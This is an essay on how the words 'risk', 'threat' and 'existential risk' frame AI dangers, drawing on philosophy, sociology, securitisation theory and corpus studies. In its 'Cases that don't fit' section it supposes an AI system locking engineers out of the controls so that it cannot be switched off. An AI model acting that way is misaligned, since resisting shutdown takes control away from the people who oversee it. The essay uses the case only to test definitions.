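# "Risk", "threat" and "existential risk": how the words used about AI's dangers affect public perception

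## The words in dispute and the people who use them

Researchers, companies, campaigners and governments use a few terms, mainly "risk", "threat" and "existential risk", to describe the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Advocates disagree about which to use, because each may give the public a different idea of how bad the danger is, where it comes from and who should deal with it.

Someone who worries that future AI systems could do enormous harm can say "AI poses risks", "AI is a threat" or "AI is an existential risk". "AI poses risks" may suggest a technology like cars or medicines, with benefits and a downside that somebody can manage. "AI is a threat" suggests something closer to an enemy. "AI is an existential risk" will sound to many people like a prediction that everyone dies, and to others like jargon. These are guesses about listeners, and only experiments can test them. "Existential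 risk" is also a technical term, and its technical meaning is wider than most people would expect.

### What "existential risk" means

The term "existential risk" comes from philosophy. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom sorted risks into six categories by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and intensity, meaning how badly each person suffers. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be "endurable" or "terminal". Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom used "existential risk" only for the global, terminal category, where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

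"Terminal" here can describe outcomes other than death. For a single person, Bostrom's examples include a lifetime prison sentence. He divides existential risks into four classes and defines only one, "bangs", by sudden extinction. In "crunches", human life goes on, but humanity never develops into anything greater. In "shrieks", an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a tiny part of what was possible. In "whimpers", one arises but slowly loses what people value.

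The definition also excludes many things that most people would call catastrophic. A world war fought with conventional weapons counts as endurable, as does a Nazi-style regime that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover. But a risk can exist even if the harm is later found to have been impossible. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom did not separate "risk" from "threat" either, and the abstract describes existential risks as "threats that could cause our extinction" or destroy humanity's potential.

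Bostrom later revised the wording, and the version people now quote most often refers to "premature" extinction and the potential for "desirable" future development. The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition in *The Precipice* (2020), a book for general readers. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" and an existential risk as the chance that one will happen. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast episode about the book from a non-profit that works on these dangers, Ord explained that extinction would leave only one of the futures still open to humanity, while a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out would leave a few poor ones.

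By this standard, the Black Death was not an existential risk because civilisation did not collapse, even though it killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps one in ten people worldwide. Something that causes no deaths could still qualify. Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared the definitions, quotes Ord's example of a civilisation that irrevocably gives up further technological progress. If humanity could have become much better than it is now, locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe.

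### Where the definition is unclear

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) found problems with most of the available definitions of existential catastrophe. Defining it as human extinction fails because humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does, and because an equally intelligent and sentient successor might replace it without great loss. "Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" is a better definition, but it excludes cases that worry researchers about as much: a nuclear war that reduces the survivors to subsistence for good, a permanent worldwide tyranny, or climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

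"Potential" covers those cases but is slippery. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and there is a 1% chance that anyone will ever overthrow it. If humanity's potential is the best future that remains possible, the takeover has destroyed nothing, since the good future is still possible. Greaves therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

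E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future before taking C into account, E_C(V) is the expected value if C happens, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The fraction α has to be large; Greaves suggests 90% but would also accept 50%. If the future is worth 100 points, and extinction and permanent dictatorship are both worth 0, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of full recovery is worth 1 point. The loss of 99 points passes either threshold, even though everybody is still alive. Greaves's preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent.

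In another of Greaves's cases, AI technology has made a dictatorship impossible to remove, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else still reasonably hopes it will fall, unaware that the catastrophe has already happened. Greaves has some sympathy with the objection that "existential" is an odd word for events that don't obviously threaten anyone's existence. One could reply that a flourishing future ceases to exist. Greaves keeps the word anyway, for continuity with earlier discussions.

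The noun "risk" causes confusion as well. Convergence Analysis found a paper on pandemics that gave certain outbreaks a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", which seems to mean "causing an existential catastrophe". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four uses of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. If an AI system gives wrong medical advice 1% of the time and the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk in the fourth sense is $5,000 per consultation. Listeners have to work out from context which sense is meant, such as a cause in "AI is an existential risk" or a probability in "the existential risk from AI is 5%".

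### What people hear instead

Specialists often say "existential risk" when they mean extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), observed that the literature uses the term more often to mean human extinction than in Bostrom's broader sense. It cited the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which described a risk that "threatens the existence of our entire species". Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives the broad definition but treats the term as interchangeable with extinction risk, because the review covers only extinction. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a survey of 395 Americans, asked about human extinction, and the median estimates of its chance were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. These estimates don't cover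 other outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship.

None of this measures what the public understands by the term, but if people who know the definition conflate "existential" with "extinction", people who have never seen it probably do too. Convergence Analysis recommends that writers who mean extinction use the word "extinction", as a widely signed 2023 statement about AI did.

"Catastrophic risk" is a related but looser term for very large harm that may fall well short of extinction. It has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes one proposal to set it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population.

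"Existential threat" has a different history from "existential risk", though the two look like synonyms. The Dictionary.com entry for *existential threat* dates the phrase's spread to the 1960s to 1980s, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, and its main rise to the 1990s and early 2000s. It can apply to anything whose survival is in question, including a country, an ideology or a business. In 2019 Joe Biden called Donald Trump an existential threat to American values, and Mark Zuckerberg used "existential" about Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up Facebook. That October the emergency-management writer Eric Holdeman (2019), in *Runner-up Word of the Year*, wrote that speakers now complete the phrase "existential threat to" however they like. The language blog Grammarphobia, in *An existential question* (2015), had already noted that people were using "existential" to convey urgency or add drama.

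People still use *existential* when humanity's survival is not at stake. Thesaurus.com's press examples for the word include a Barron's remark that missed deadlines are no existential threat to "a Musk stock", and a newer set of examples includes a speech to MPs in May 2026 about an existential threat to the future of the UK. Merriam-Webster's entry quotes an April 2026 sentence in which *Fortune* blames AI for the "existential crisis" facing a company's new chief executive. A reader who sees "AI is an existential threat" may therefore reasonably wonder whether it threatens a film studio, a profession, democracy or the human species, and only the last of these is close to what Bostrom had in mind.

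### The groups in the argument

Existential-risk researchers study dangers to humanity as a whole, from asteroids and engineered pandemics to AI. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 partly to study these dangers, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. Many of these researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Ord, one of its co-founders, divides it into people who work on global poverty, people who work on the treatment of animals, and "longtermists", who think that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Existential risk matters so much to longtermists because later generations can repair many other kinds of harm, but not one that prevents them from existing.

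AI safety and AI ethics are the two research fields closest to the dispute. Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, separates them mostly by emphasis. AI safety researchers focus on what happens when AI systems become capable enough to compete with humanity for control. AI ethics researchers focus on immediate harms, such as biased systems, deepfakes, breaches of privacy and AI's energy use. Writers often call these "long-term" and "near-term" issues. Häggström would drop those labels because many experts now expect the decisive AI advances within years.

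Relations between the fields can be poor. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, said that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this is exaggerated, and finds that the demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, where people complain that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that are already happening. Häggström's essay states that his own sympathies lie with AI safety, which may have influenced his account of the conflict. Kasirzadeh adds that the two sides differ in worldview. Prominent writers on existential risk often hold effective altruist or longtermist views, which some AI ethics researchers regard as irrelevant or as objectionable in themselves. These critics associate the term "existential risk" with a particular movement.

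The camps overlap, however. Häggström has taught AI ethics and sat on committees about it while publishing mainly on safety, and other researchers have long pointed to questions that belong to both fields. Large language models are the obvious recent example. Kasirzadeh tries to join the two fields by arguing that disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption could build up and weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. On that view, the problems that AI ethics studies are themselves a source of existential risk, even without a superintelligent machine. A speaker's use of the term "existential risk" therefore doesn't reliably show which camp they belong to or which scenario they have in mind.

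### Frames, and the difference between a word and a message

Social scientists study such disputes as questions of framing. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some of its features and leaves others out. A framing effect is a change in people's judgments or choices caused by that presentation.

Equivalency framing gives the same information in different words. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 out of 100 die. The facts are identical, so any difference in patients' decisions must come from the wording.

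Emphasis framing stresses different considerations about one subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, including messages about jobs, children and existential risk. Those about jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. These results can help a campaigner choose a topic, but they do not show that the phrase "existential risk" puts people off. Messages about job loss and extinction also differ in the harm they describe, how near and believable it is, and whether the listener can picture it. The same extinction message without the phrase might have done just as badly.

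To isolate the effect of a phrase, researchers need a word-swap experiment, in which they randomly assign people to read versions of a text that differ in a single term. Half might read that AI poses an existential risk and half that it poses an existential threat. The results are harder to interpret when the terms differ in meaning. For Greaves or Ord, replacing "existential risk" with "extinction risk" narrows the claim, because it no longer covers permanent dictatorships. But a reader who already took "existential" to mean extinction would see the same claim in different words. The result therefore depends on what participants thought the terms meant before the experiment.

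## What "risk", "danger" and "threat" imply about gain, intention and responsibility

Dictionaries treat "risk", "danger" and "threat" as near-synonyms. Knowles's *The riskiness of Risk* reproduces the entry for "risk" in Webster's Third, which begins with the possibility of loss or injury and lists "danger", "peril" and "threat" as equivalents. Linguists, sociologists and security scholars have tried to distinguish the words, mostly by asking whether somebody made a decision, hoped to gain from it or meant to do harm. Some of them describe how people use the words, while others propose how scholars should use them, and the public may not follow those proposals.

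### The parts of a risk

The linguist Charles Fillmore and the lexicographer Sue Atkins published the best-known analysis of "risk" in 1992, after sorting 1,770 examples of the word from a large collection of texts. They described a "frame" for it, which in their sense (unlike that of the framing literature) is the situation that people must know about to understand a word. Nobody can understand "sell", for instance, without knowing about buyers, goods and money.

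Bondi and Nocella (2022) summarise the parts of the "risk" frame in *Risk and Threat during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. The table below lists these parts, using the example of a father who drives his daughter through a snowstorm so that she can sit an exam.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The person who does the risky thing | The father |
| Deed | The act that creates the risky situation | Setting off in the snow |
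| Risky situation | The state of affairs in which someone is at risk | Being on an icy road |
| Chance | Uncertainty about the future | They may or may not crash |
| Harm | The unwelcome outcome | A crash |
| Victim | Whoever suffers if the harm occurs | Father, daughter, other drivers |
| Valued object | The possession of the victim that is in danger | Their lives, the car |
| Intended gain | What the actor hopes to get by taking the risk | A place at university |
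| Purpose | What the actor means to do by the deed | Reaching the exam hall |
| Beneficiary | The person who should benefit | The daughter |
| Motivation | The psychological source of the behaviour | Love, or ambition |

Speakers rarely mention all of these. "People with dementia are at higher risk" has a victim but no actor. "He risked his life" has an actor and a valued object, while "he risked financial ruin" has an actor and a harm. Knowles suspects that "he risked his life" is short for "he risked the loss of his life", since a person can run the risk of death but not "the risk of life". He also speculates that speakers might say "risked his life" when the chance of dying was 7% and "risked death" when it was 70%.

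The frame for "risk" includes a possible gain, but a risk doesn't have to involve one. Knowles quotes George Crabb's nineteenth-century dictionary of synonyms, which separates "risk" from "venture" on this point. A merchant ventures money in the hope of profit. A general who risks a battle often does so from necessity, because doing nothing looks worse than losing. For Crabb, "risk" implies a choice between alternatives and only "venture" implies the hope of something good, but modern speakers use "risk" for both.

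### Whose decision it was

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished risk from danger by how people explain a possible loss. It is a risk if they attribute it to a decision and a danger if they attribute it to something outside. In *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, Iguchi lists the outside causes Luhmann had in mind: God, demons, nature and other individuals.

The same event can be both a risk and a danger when a decision affects people who didn't make it. Suppose a factory owner stores chemicals beside a river. A leak is a risk for the owner, who decided to store them there, but a danger for the people downstream, who had no part in the decision and face the leak as something from outside, like a flood. Luhmann thought that decision-makers and the people they affect therefore see the same possible loss differently, and that further study of the chemicals would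 not settle the difference.

Iguchi uses this idea to analyse the argument over who and what caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster. A tsunami struck the plant, which sounds like a danger. But people had decided where to build the plant and how high to make its sea wall, so one can also describe the accident as the result of a risk the operator took. Whichever description prevails largely settles who should pay.

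In Luhmann's terms, a danger can also become a risk without any change in the hazard. He counted a failure to act as a decision if it was clear enough what somebody should have done. A disease is a danger before a vaccine exists, but once people can choose whether to have the vaccine, catching the disease becomes a risk of refusing it. This doesn't make the decision-maker guilty, because Luhmann was describing how people trace a loss back to a cause, and a sensible decision can cause a loss.

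### Whether anybody meant harm

Luhmann's scheme puts an industrial accident and a bombing in the same category for the victims, since both come from other people's decisions. Battistelli and Galantino (2019), in *Dangers, risks and threats*, separate them by the decision-maker's intention. In their scheme, a risk comes from people who are trying to produce a benefit, and the harm is an unintended side effect. A threat comes from people who deliberately try to harm others. A danger involves no human intention. Battistelli (2017), in *Paura e conflitti*, for example, classes an earthquake as a danger, a power plant as a risk, and a military or terrorist attack as a threat.

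Battistelli and Galantino think the distinction may help explain why threats attract more public attention than risks, and why people and institutions mobilise more readily against them. That would interest anyone who wants the public to act on AI. But they argue from cases in health, migration, terrorism and other fields, and these cases differ in much more than the label. A terrorist attack has a culprit and a date, and it produces pictures of victims. Air pollution has none of these, and calling it a threat would not change that. People may respond to evidence of hostile intent but not to the word "threat" when someone applies it to something else.

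A French survey gives more direct evidence about the words. The social psychologist Jodelet reports that Bonardi (2017) asked a representative sample of the French population what "risk", "danger" and "threat" brought to mind. "Threat" produced the most extreme and negative assessments. People thought of threats as more formidable, more random and harder to control, and felt more vulnerable to them. But the survey asked about French words, without any context. People may have thought of terrorism when they heard "threat" and skiing when they heard "risk", and so rated different things. We therefore can't conclude from the survey that people would fear AI more if a speaker called it a threat.

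Biasini and Mergier (2016) observe in *The change in public attitudes to danger* that people can take a risk, but there is no such thing as "threat-taking"; people can only live under a threat. Both run consultancies, and they were trying to explain why the public resists industrial projects that experts consider safe. They suggest that experts think in terms of risk, comparing costs with benefits, while much of the public thinks in terms of threat. Nobody can prove that a threat is absent, and strenuous reassurance only adds to the suspicion. People who think this way favour precaution, which here means not going ahead with the project.

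Biasini and Mergier offer this as a hypothesis, but one of their examples fits it well. Some people worry that radiation from mobile phones is bad for their health, yet almost everybody uses a phone. Instead, people oppose the masts near their homes. A phone obviously benefits its owner, but a mast seems to bring nothing to the people who live under it, even though their phones wouldn't work without masts. By the same reasoning, someone who uses a chatbot every day may think of AI as a risk worth taking, while someone who expects to lose a job to it has no gain to set against the harm.

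Battistelli and Galantino expect threats to mobilise people, whereas Biasini and Mergier write that thinking in terms of threat produces an inability to act. The two views can be reconciled, because the residents who cannot weigh up the mast rationally, on Biasini and Mergier's account, can still organise against it. If "threat" has a similar effect with AI, the word would be more useful to campaigners who want to stop the technology than to those who want to regulate it and keep its benefits.

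### What specialists mean

Engineers and insurers usually use "risk" in the last of Kasirzadeh's four senses, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If an investment has a 95% chance of gaining £10 and a 5% chance of losing £100, the risk in this sense is 0.05 × £100 = £5, regardless of the possible gain.

In finance, "risk" often means how far returns may stray from their average, in either direction. The usual measure is the variance:

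Var(R) = E[(R − μ)²]

Here R is the return, μ is its expected value, and E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The investment above has an expected return of £4.50 and a variance of about 575. If the possible gain rises from £10 to £20 and nothing else changes, the variance rises to 684. The investment is now riskier in the financial sense, although the investor cannot lose more than before and the insurer's figure is still £5.

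Economists have used a narrower definition, which Knowles quotes from *The Penguin Dictionary of Economics*. A decision is subject to risk when it has a range of possible outcomes and people know the objective probability of each. If they don't know the probabilities, the decision is subject to uncertainty. Roulette involves risk in this sense, but Knowles questions whether nuclear war does, asking how anybody could work out the probabilities and noting that statisticians themselves argue about such cases. The probability that AI will cause human extinction is no easier to work out, because there is no record of past cases. A forecaster who puts it at 5% is making a judgement, so by this definition "AI risk" should be called "AI uncertainty".

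Risk researchers have partly moved away from probability for this reason. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, cite the risk scientist Terje Aven, who defines risk as an uncertain consequence of an event or activity for something that humans value. Aven treats probability as only one way to describe the uncertainty. His definition can apply to AI, and it includes good consequences as well as bad ones.

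"Threat" has technical meanings too. Security analysts commonly judge a threat by both intention and capability. A hostile state with no army is not much of a threat, and neither is a well-armed ally. Other specialists leave intention out. Webler, in *Risk Perception*, treats a risk as the chance that a specific threat will cause a specific harm, and the threat can be a hurricane or a pesticide. If a hurricane has a 10% chance of destroying a house, the hurricane is the threat and the 10% chance is the risk. A researcher trained in this tradition can write without contradiction that AI is a threat and that the risk from it is low.

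### Emergency measures and long-term precaution

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a theory of what speakers achieve when they present something as a threat to survival, a process it calls securitisation. The three were members of what became known as the Copenhagen School. Wæver had already described the idea in an essay, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, which treats "security" as a speech act rather than a state of being safe. Saying the word performs an action, as making a promise or a bet does. When representatives of a state call a development a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

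In Wæver's theory, a security problem is one that could decide whether a state survives as a sovereign state. Leaders must deal with it first, because if they fail, no other question will matter. Longtermists reason similarly about extinction, but on behalf of humanity and all later generations rather than a state.

According to Morsut and Engen, a securitising actor points to a threat, to something worth protecting (the "referent object") and to the extraordinary measures that would protect it. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it. For example, a minister might tell parliament that advanced AI could destroy the country and ask for the power to close data centres without a court order. If parliament agrees, the minister has securitised AI.

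Wæver was wary of treating issues as security problems, because those who hold power decide what counts as one and can easily use that privilege for their own ends. The word "security" also brings to mind a threat and a defence, with the state in the leading role, which he thought was "not always an improvement" for subjects such as the environment. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), members of the Copenhagen School also worried that responses would escalate beyond legal and political limits, as in the "security dilemma". One state takes steps to defend itself, other states cannot tell whether those steps are defensive and take their own precautions, and everyone ends up less secure. A government that came to see AI as a threat to national survival might therefore slow its own laboratories down, or tell them to hurry because a rival has laboratories too.

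Some later scholars think the effect comes from uttering the word "security" itself, while others think it depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what circumstances. If the second group is right, a campaigner who writes "AI is a threat" on social media does something quite different from a defence minister who uses the same words in parliament. An experiment that shows the sentence to anonymous volunteers may then miss the effect entirely.

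Securitisation theory covered risks less fully than threats. Some writers argued that risk had become the new security, because talk of risk lets governments make exceptional measures permanent and aim them at hypothetical dangers. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that presenting something as a risk is a different speech act from presenting it as a threat, with different results. Threats are direct causes of harm, whereas risks are conditions that make harm possible. Governments respond to threats by defending a valued object against them, but they respond to risks by managing the underlying conditions through permanent programmes that make the object less vulnerable.

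Responding to AI as a threat might mean seizing the computers that run one particular system, while responding to it as a risk might mean licensing developers, requiring tests before release, and making sure that hospitals and power grids can work without AI. Researchers have since studied which of these approaches governments take.

The contrast is less clear in practice than in theory. Morsut and Engen use the Covid-19 lockdowns to illustrate risk thinking, arguing that the authorities explained the measures openly and the public saw them as legitimate. But the lockdowns also seem to fit the description of securitisation, because they were extraordinary measures by most people's standards and a securitisation, too, succeeds when its audience accepts it.

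### Three sentences about AI

The schemes are easier to compare when applied to the same sentences. Each sentence below could appear in an article about the same worry.

| Sentence | Who acts | Who gains | Who suffers | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Companies are risking human extinction." | The companies | Unstated, but presumably the companies | Everyone | The companies |
| "AI is a threat to humanity." | AI | Nobody, unless AI does | Humanity | AI, if it can be |
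| "Humanity faces existential risk from AI." | Nobody | Nobody | Humanity | Nobody |

"Companies are risking human extinction" has the same grammar as "he risked financial ruin", with an actor and a harm. Listeners have to infer the deed, probably building ever more capable systems, and the intended gain, which might be profit, prestige or a cure for cancer. A mountaineer who risks his life is both actor and victim, and usually the beneficiary as well. Here the companies act, but what Fillmore and Atkins call the valued object is everyone's survival. Luhmann would call extinction a risk for the executives who decide and a danger for the billions of people who were never asked.

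The speaker clearly blames the companies, but in Battistelli and Galantino's scheme the sentence describes them fairly favourably, as risk-takers who seek some benefit and don't want the harm. The companies could also argue, in the manner of Crabb's general, that a less careful rival would build the same systems anyway and that holding back would be worse. This defence would make little sense unless people thought the companies had made a decision.

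The sentence "AI is a threat to humanity" doesn't mention the companies that build AI. Its subject is AI, which on Battistelli and Galantino's definition of a threat is also the party that intends harm. An executive at an AI company can say this comfortably, as if AI had come from somewhere else. In Luhmann's terms, the people who made the decision are talking about a risk as though it were a danger. The sentence also contains two of the things a securitising actor needs, a threat and something to protect, but not extraordinary measures or an audience that has agreed to them. Listeners who want someone to take charge may look for a defender, which could be the state or even the company itself.

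In "Humanity faces existential risk from AI", humanity is the subject but doesn't do anything. It "faces" the risk as a coastal town faces a storm. Luhmann would call this a danger, despite the word "risk", because the sentence doesn't attribute the harm to anyone's decision. "Humanity" could also be read as the species that builds AI and might die of it, so that everyone shares the responsibility. But most people have had no say in whether AI is built, and a responsibility shared by eight billion people is hard to enforce against any of them.

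In Corry's scheme, the phrase "existential risk" combines two kinds of politics. "Existential" belongs with securitisation, in which a threat to survival leads to emergency measures, while "risk" belongs with long-term management, which Corry describes as lacking the existential threat that leads to exceptional measures. Someone who hears the phrase could reasonably expect a call to shut AI laboratories immediately or to set up a standing committee, and people who use the term have asked for both.

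Much more of the difference between the three sentences, though, comes from their subjects and verbs than from their nouns. A sentence about a threat can name the companies, as in "Companies are threatening humanity by building AI", and a sentence about a risk can leave them out, as in "AI carries a risk of human extinction". A word-swap experiment would therefore be fairer if it compared "AI poses a risk to humanity" with "AI poses a threat to humanity" instead of using the first two sentences in the table. If Battistelli and Galantino's distinction matches how people understand the words, readers of the "threat" version should be more likely to imagine hostile intent and to want somebody to act.

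### Cases that don't fit

AI safety researchers worry more about misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, than about systems that hate people. Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise a factory's output. The system works out that it will produce nothing if someone switches it off, so it locks the engineers out of the controls. The company wanted a benefit and got an unintended harm, which makes this a risk in Battistelli and Galantino's scheme. But the system also acted deliberately against particular people, which looks like a threat.

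"Ill-intentioned" can mean acting against people on purpose or wishing them harm. In human beings the two usually go together, but a bank robber who shoots a guard may have nothing against the guard, and everyone would still call the robber a threat. By that standard, the system in the factory is also a threat. Suppose instead that the system never opposes anybody but drains the local reservoir to cool its machines. The harm is a side effect, as with a polluting factory, but it comes from pursuing a benefit that no human being wanted. Battistelli and Galantino define risk by positive *human* intention, so this case is hard to classify.

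A security analyst could call an AI system a threat without attributing malice to it if it had a plan that endangers people and the means to carry it out, which are close enough to intention and capability. But analysts normally judge intention from an adversary's history, interests and public statements, and it is not obvious what the equivalents would be for a new AI system. They might have to judge the system by capability alone, and then every sufficiently powerful system would count as a threat.

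"AI is a threat" is a poor description of misuse because it leaves out the only people who intend harm. If a terrorist group uses a chatbot to help design a pathogen, the terrorists intend the harm, and the chatbot only adds to the group's capability.

Ordinary usage is looser than any of these schemes, as Jodelet's discussion of "threat" shows. French dictionaries give the intention to harm as the first sense and a sign of something to be feared, which doesn't have to come from human action, as a secondary one. Jodelet accepts that global environmental threats involve collective responsibility rather than intention. Bostrom's description of existential risks as "threats" fits this looser sense. Listeners may still misunderstand a speaker who uses "threat" this way about AI as claiming that AI is hostile, and reply that a computer program has no reason to hate anyone.

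"Existential risk" has a different problem. It doesn't bring a gain to mind, as it should if a risk is something people accept in pursuit of a gain. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions specify the size and permanence of the loss but not its origin. An asteroid strike is an existential risk although nobody stands to profit from it. Luhmann would call it a danger, at least until people are able to deflect the asteroid and decide not to pay to do so. A plague that terrorists design to kill everyone is an existential risk and, for Battistelli and Galantino, a threat. An AI system that a company builds for profit and then loses control of can be an existential risk in the full sense of "risk", with a decision, an actor and an intended gain. Because the same term covers all three cases, listeners can't tell from it whether anyone accepted the possibility of disaster in pursuit of a gain.

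A speaker who wants listeners to know who decided to accept a danger, and why, has to say so: "AI companies are accepting a chance of human extinction because they expect to make a great deal of money." Most of the accusation is in those added claims, which the companies can dispute. Choosing between "risk" and "threat" would do little to settle that dispute.

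## What large text collections show about the two words

Luhmann, Battistelli and Galantino drew their distinctions for sociology, and ordinary writers may not follow them. Linguists can check by searching a corpus, a large electronic collection of texts. They count how often a word occurs, list the words that appear near it unusually often, and read a sample of the sentences that contain it.

The words that often appear near a word can reveal a connotation that its definition leaves out. *Colligation, lexis, pattern, and text* gives the example of "cause", which the linguist Michael Stubbs studied. Writers mostly use the verb for bad things such as damage and disease, even though people can also cause joy. As a result, the word itself begins to sound negative, an effect linguists call semantic prosody.

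To decide which neighbours are unusually frequent, researchers compare the actual number of meetings with the number that chance would produce. Li, Hills and Hertwig (2020), in *A brief history of risk*, used a standard measure called positive pointwise mutual information:

PPMI(a, b) = max(0, log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))])

Here p(a) and p(b) are the chances of finding each word in a stretch of five words, and p(a, b) is the chance of finding both. Suppose "risk" occurs in one stretch in 1,000 and "cancer" in one in 2,000. If the words occurred independently, both would appear in one stretch in 2 million. If both appear in one in 100,000, that is 20 times as often as expected by chance, and the score is log 20, or about 3. A word's scores with thousands of other words make up its profile, and words with similar profiles usually have similar meanings.

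Judging a word by the words around it can mislead, because a word can often appear near negative words without being negative itself. "Ambulance" often appears near "crash" and "injured", but most injured people welcome an ambulance. Reading the full sentences helps, but a collection of several million books is too large for anyone to read in full.

### Who acts and who suffers

In *The Semantic Distinction Between "Risk" and "Danger"*, Boholm (2012) used the 100-million-word British National Corpus to examine what part decisions play in the meaning of each word. Like Fillmore and Atkins, Boholm looked for the roles that people and things have in the situations the words describe.

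The difference is clearest in the verbs. People who "risk" something usually stand to lose it themselves, whereas people who "endanger" something usually expose someone else to harm. A climber who sets off in a storm risks her own life and endangers the rescuers. Writers also tend to use "risk", but not "danger", when describing rational action in pursuit of a goal.

Boholm concludes that this confirms Luhmann's analysis "to some extent". The verbs fit Luhmann's division between people who make decisions and people affected by them, but the nouns fit it less well. Writers commonly use both "risk" and "danger" for the possible bad results of what people do, so a reader probably can't tell whose decision is to blame from whether a writer says "the dangers of AI" or "the risks of AI".

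"Companies are risking human extinction" is a slightly unusual sentence by Boholm's pattern, because nearly all the people who would die had no part in the decision. "Companies are endangering humanity" is more typical English and makes it clearer that the companies are exposing other people to harm. A campaigner making that accusation may do better to replace "risking" with "endangering" than to argue about nouns such as "risk" and "threat".

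American newspapers have become less likely to describe risk as something people choose to take. Zinn and McDonald, in *Changing Discourse-Semantics of Risk*, collected every article containing the word "risk" between 1987 and 2014 in six papers, including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*. They used software to label the grammar of each sentence and identify who was acting. People were less and less often the ones acting in expressions such as "take a risk", "run a risk" and "put at risk". "Calculated risk" became rarer, while expressions that merely raise the possibility of a bad outcome became more common.

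Zinn and McDonald also found a widening gap between powerful people, who take risks, and relatively powerless groups, who are "at risk". The powerful mostly take social risks, while the powerless face illness, injury and death. The papers increasingly describe the powerless as lacking control, especially over their health, so many of their risks are what Luhmann calls dangers.

"Humanity faces existential risk from AI" follows a common newspaper pattern in which "risk" appears without a decision-maker. The sentence leaves out the companies' decisions, but it would be unfair to assume that the writer chose "risk" to hide them. Someone who has read for years about patients at risk of diabetes has often seen the word used this way.

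### Whether "risk" is a negative word

Li and colleagues tracked the word "risk" across two centuries. Their main source was Google's collection of more than 8 million books, about 6% of all books ever published. They checked some of the results against 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and the 400-million-word Corpus of Historical American English.

The researchers found that writers use "risk" about four times as often as they did in the 1950s, with most of the growth since about 1970. French, German, Italian and Spanish books show similar increases. The word also spread in the American corpus, where fiction makes up about half of the text in every decade, which suggests that the growth isn't simply due to Google adding more medical journals. "Danger" and "fear" have declined steadily for two hundred years and "hazard" has stayed rare, so writers did not become gloomier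 in general.

The words closest to "risk" have changed too. In the American corpus, its five nearest neighbours were "loss", "expense", "danger", "trouble" and "run" in 1820, and "disease", "diabetes", "cancer", "rate" and "factors" in 2000. Li and colleagues scored how closely each word's profile in 2000 resembled its profile in 1820, with 1 meaning no change. In Google's books, "risk" scored 0.36, while "danger", "fear" and "hazard" scored between 0.56 and 0.61. "Danger" and "hazard" stayed close to words like "harm", "peril" and "threat", but "risk" moved towards "prevalence" and "prevention".

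The subjects discussed in terms of "risk" changed along with the words around it. War dominated writing about risk in the later nineteenth century, nuclear weapons and nuclear power peaked around 1985, and chronic diseases have led since the 1970s. Someone who talks about the "risk" of human extinction is therefore using a word that readers mostly meet in connection with cholesterol and smoking, where the harm comes to one person at a time and a doctor can suggest ways to reduce it. This may make extinction sound more manageable than the speaker intends, but a corpus can't show whether it does.

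Li and colleagues measured how pleasant or unpleasant the words near "risk" were, using ratings of 13,915 English words, each rated by about 30 people. For each year, they averaged the ratings of these nearby words. In the early 1800s this average was more positive for "risk" than for "danger", "fear", "hazard" or "death". The average for "risk" then fell more or less continuously, and by the end of the twentieth century it was lower than the averages for "danger", "hazard" and "death".

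Taken literally, that would make "risk" a more unpleasant word than "death", which is hard to believe. The result probably reflects the words that appear around "risk". For example, a sentence about a drug that reduces the risk of cancer puts "risk" next to an unpleasant word even though the news is good. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the sentiment of the context, not the word itself, though they think a word that constantly appears in negative contexts is likely to pick up bad connotations. Their result is good evidence that people write about risk in connection with worse things than they used to, but weaker evidence that the word has become more frightening.

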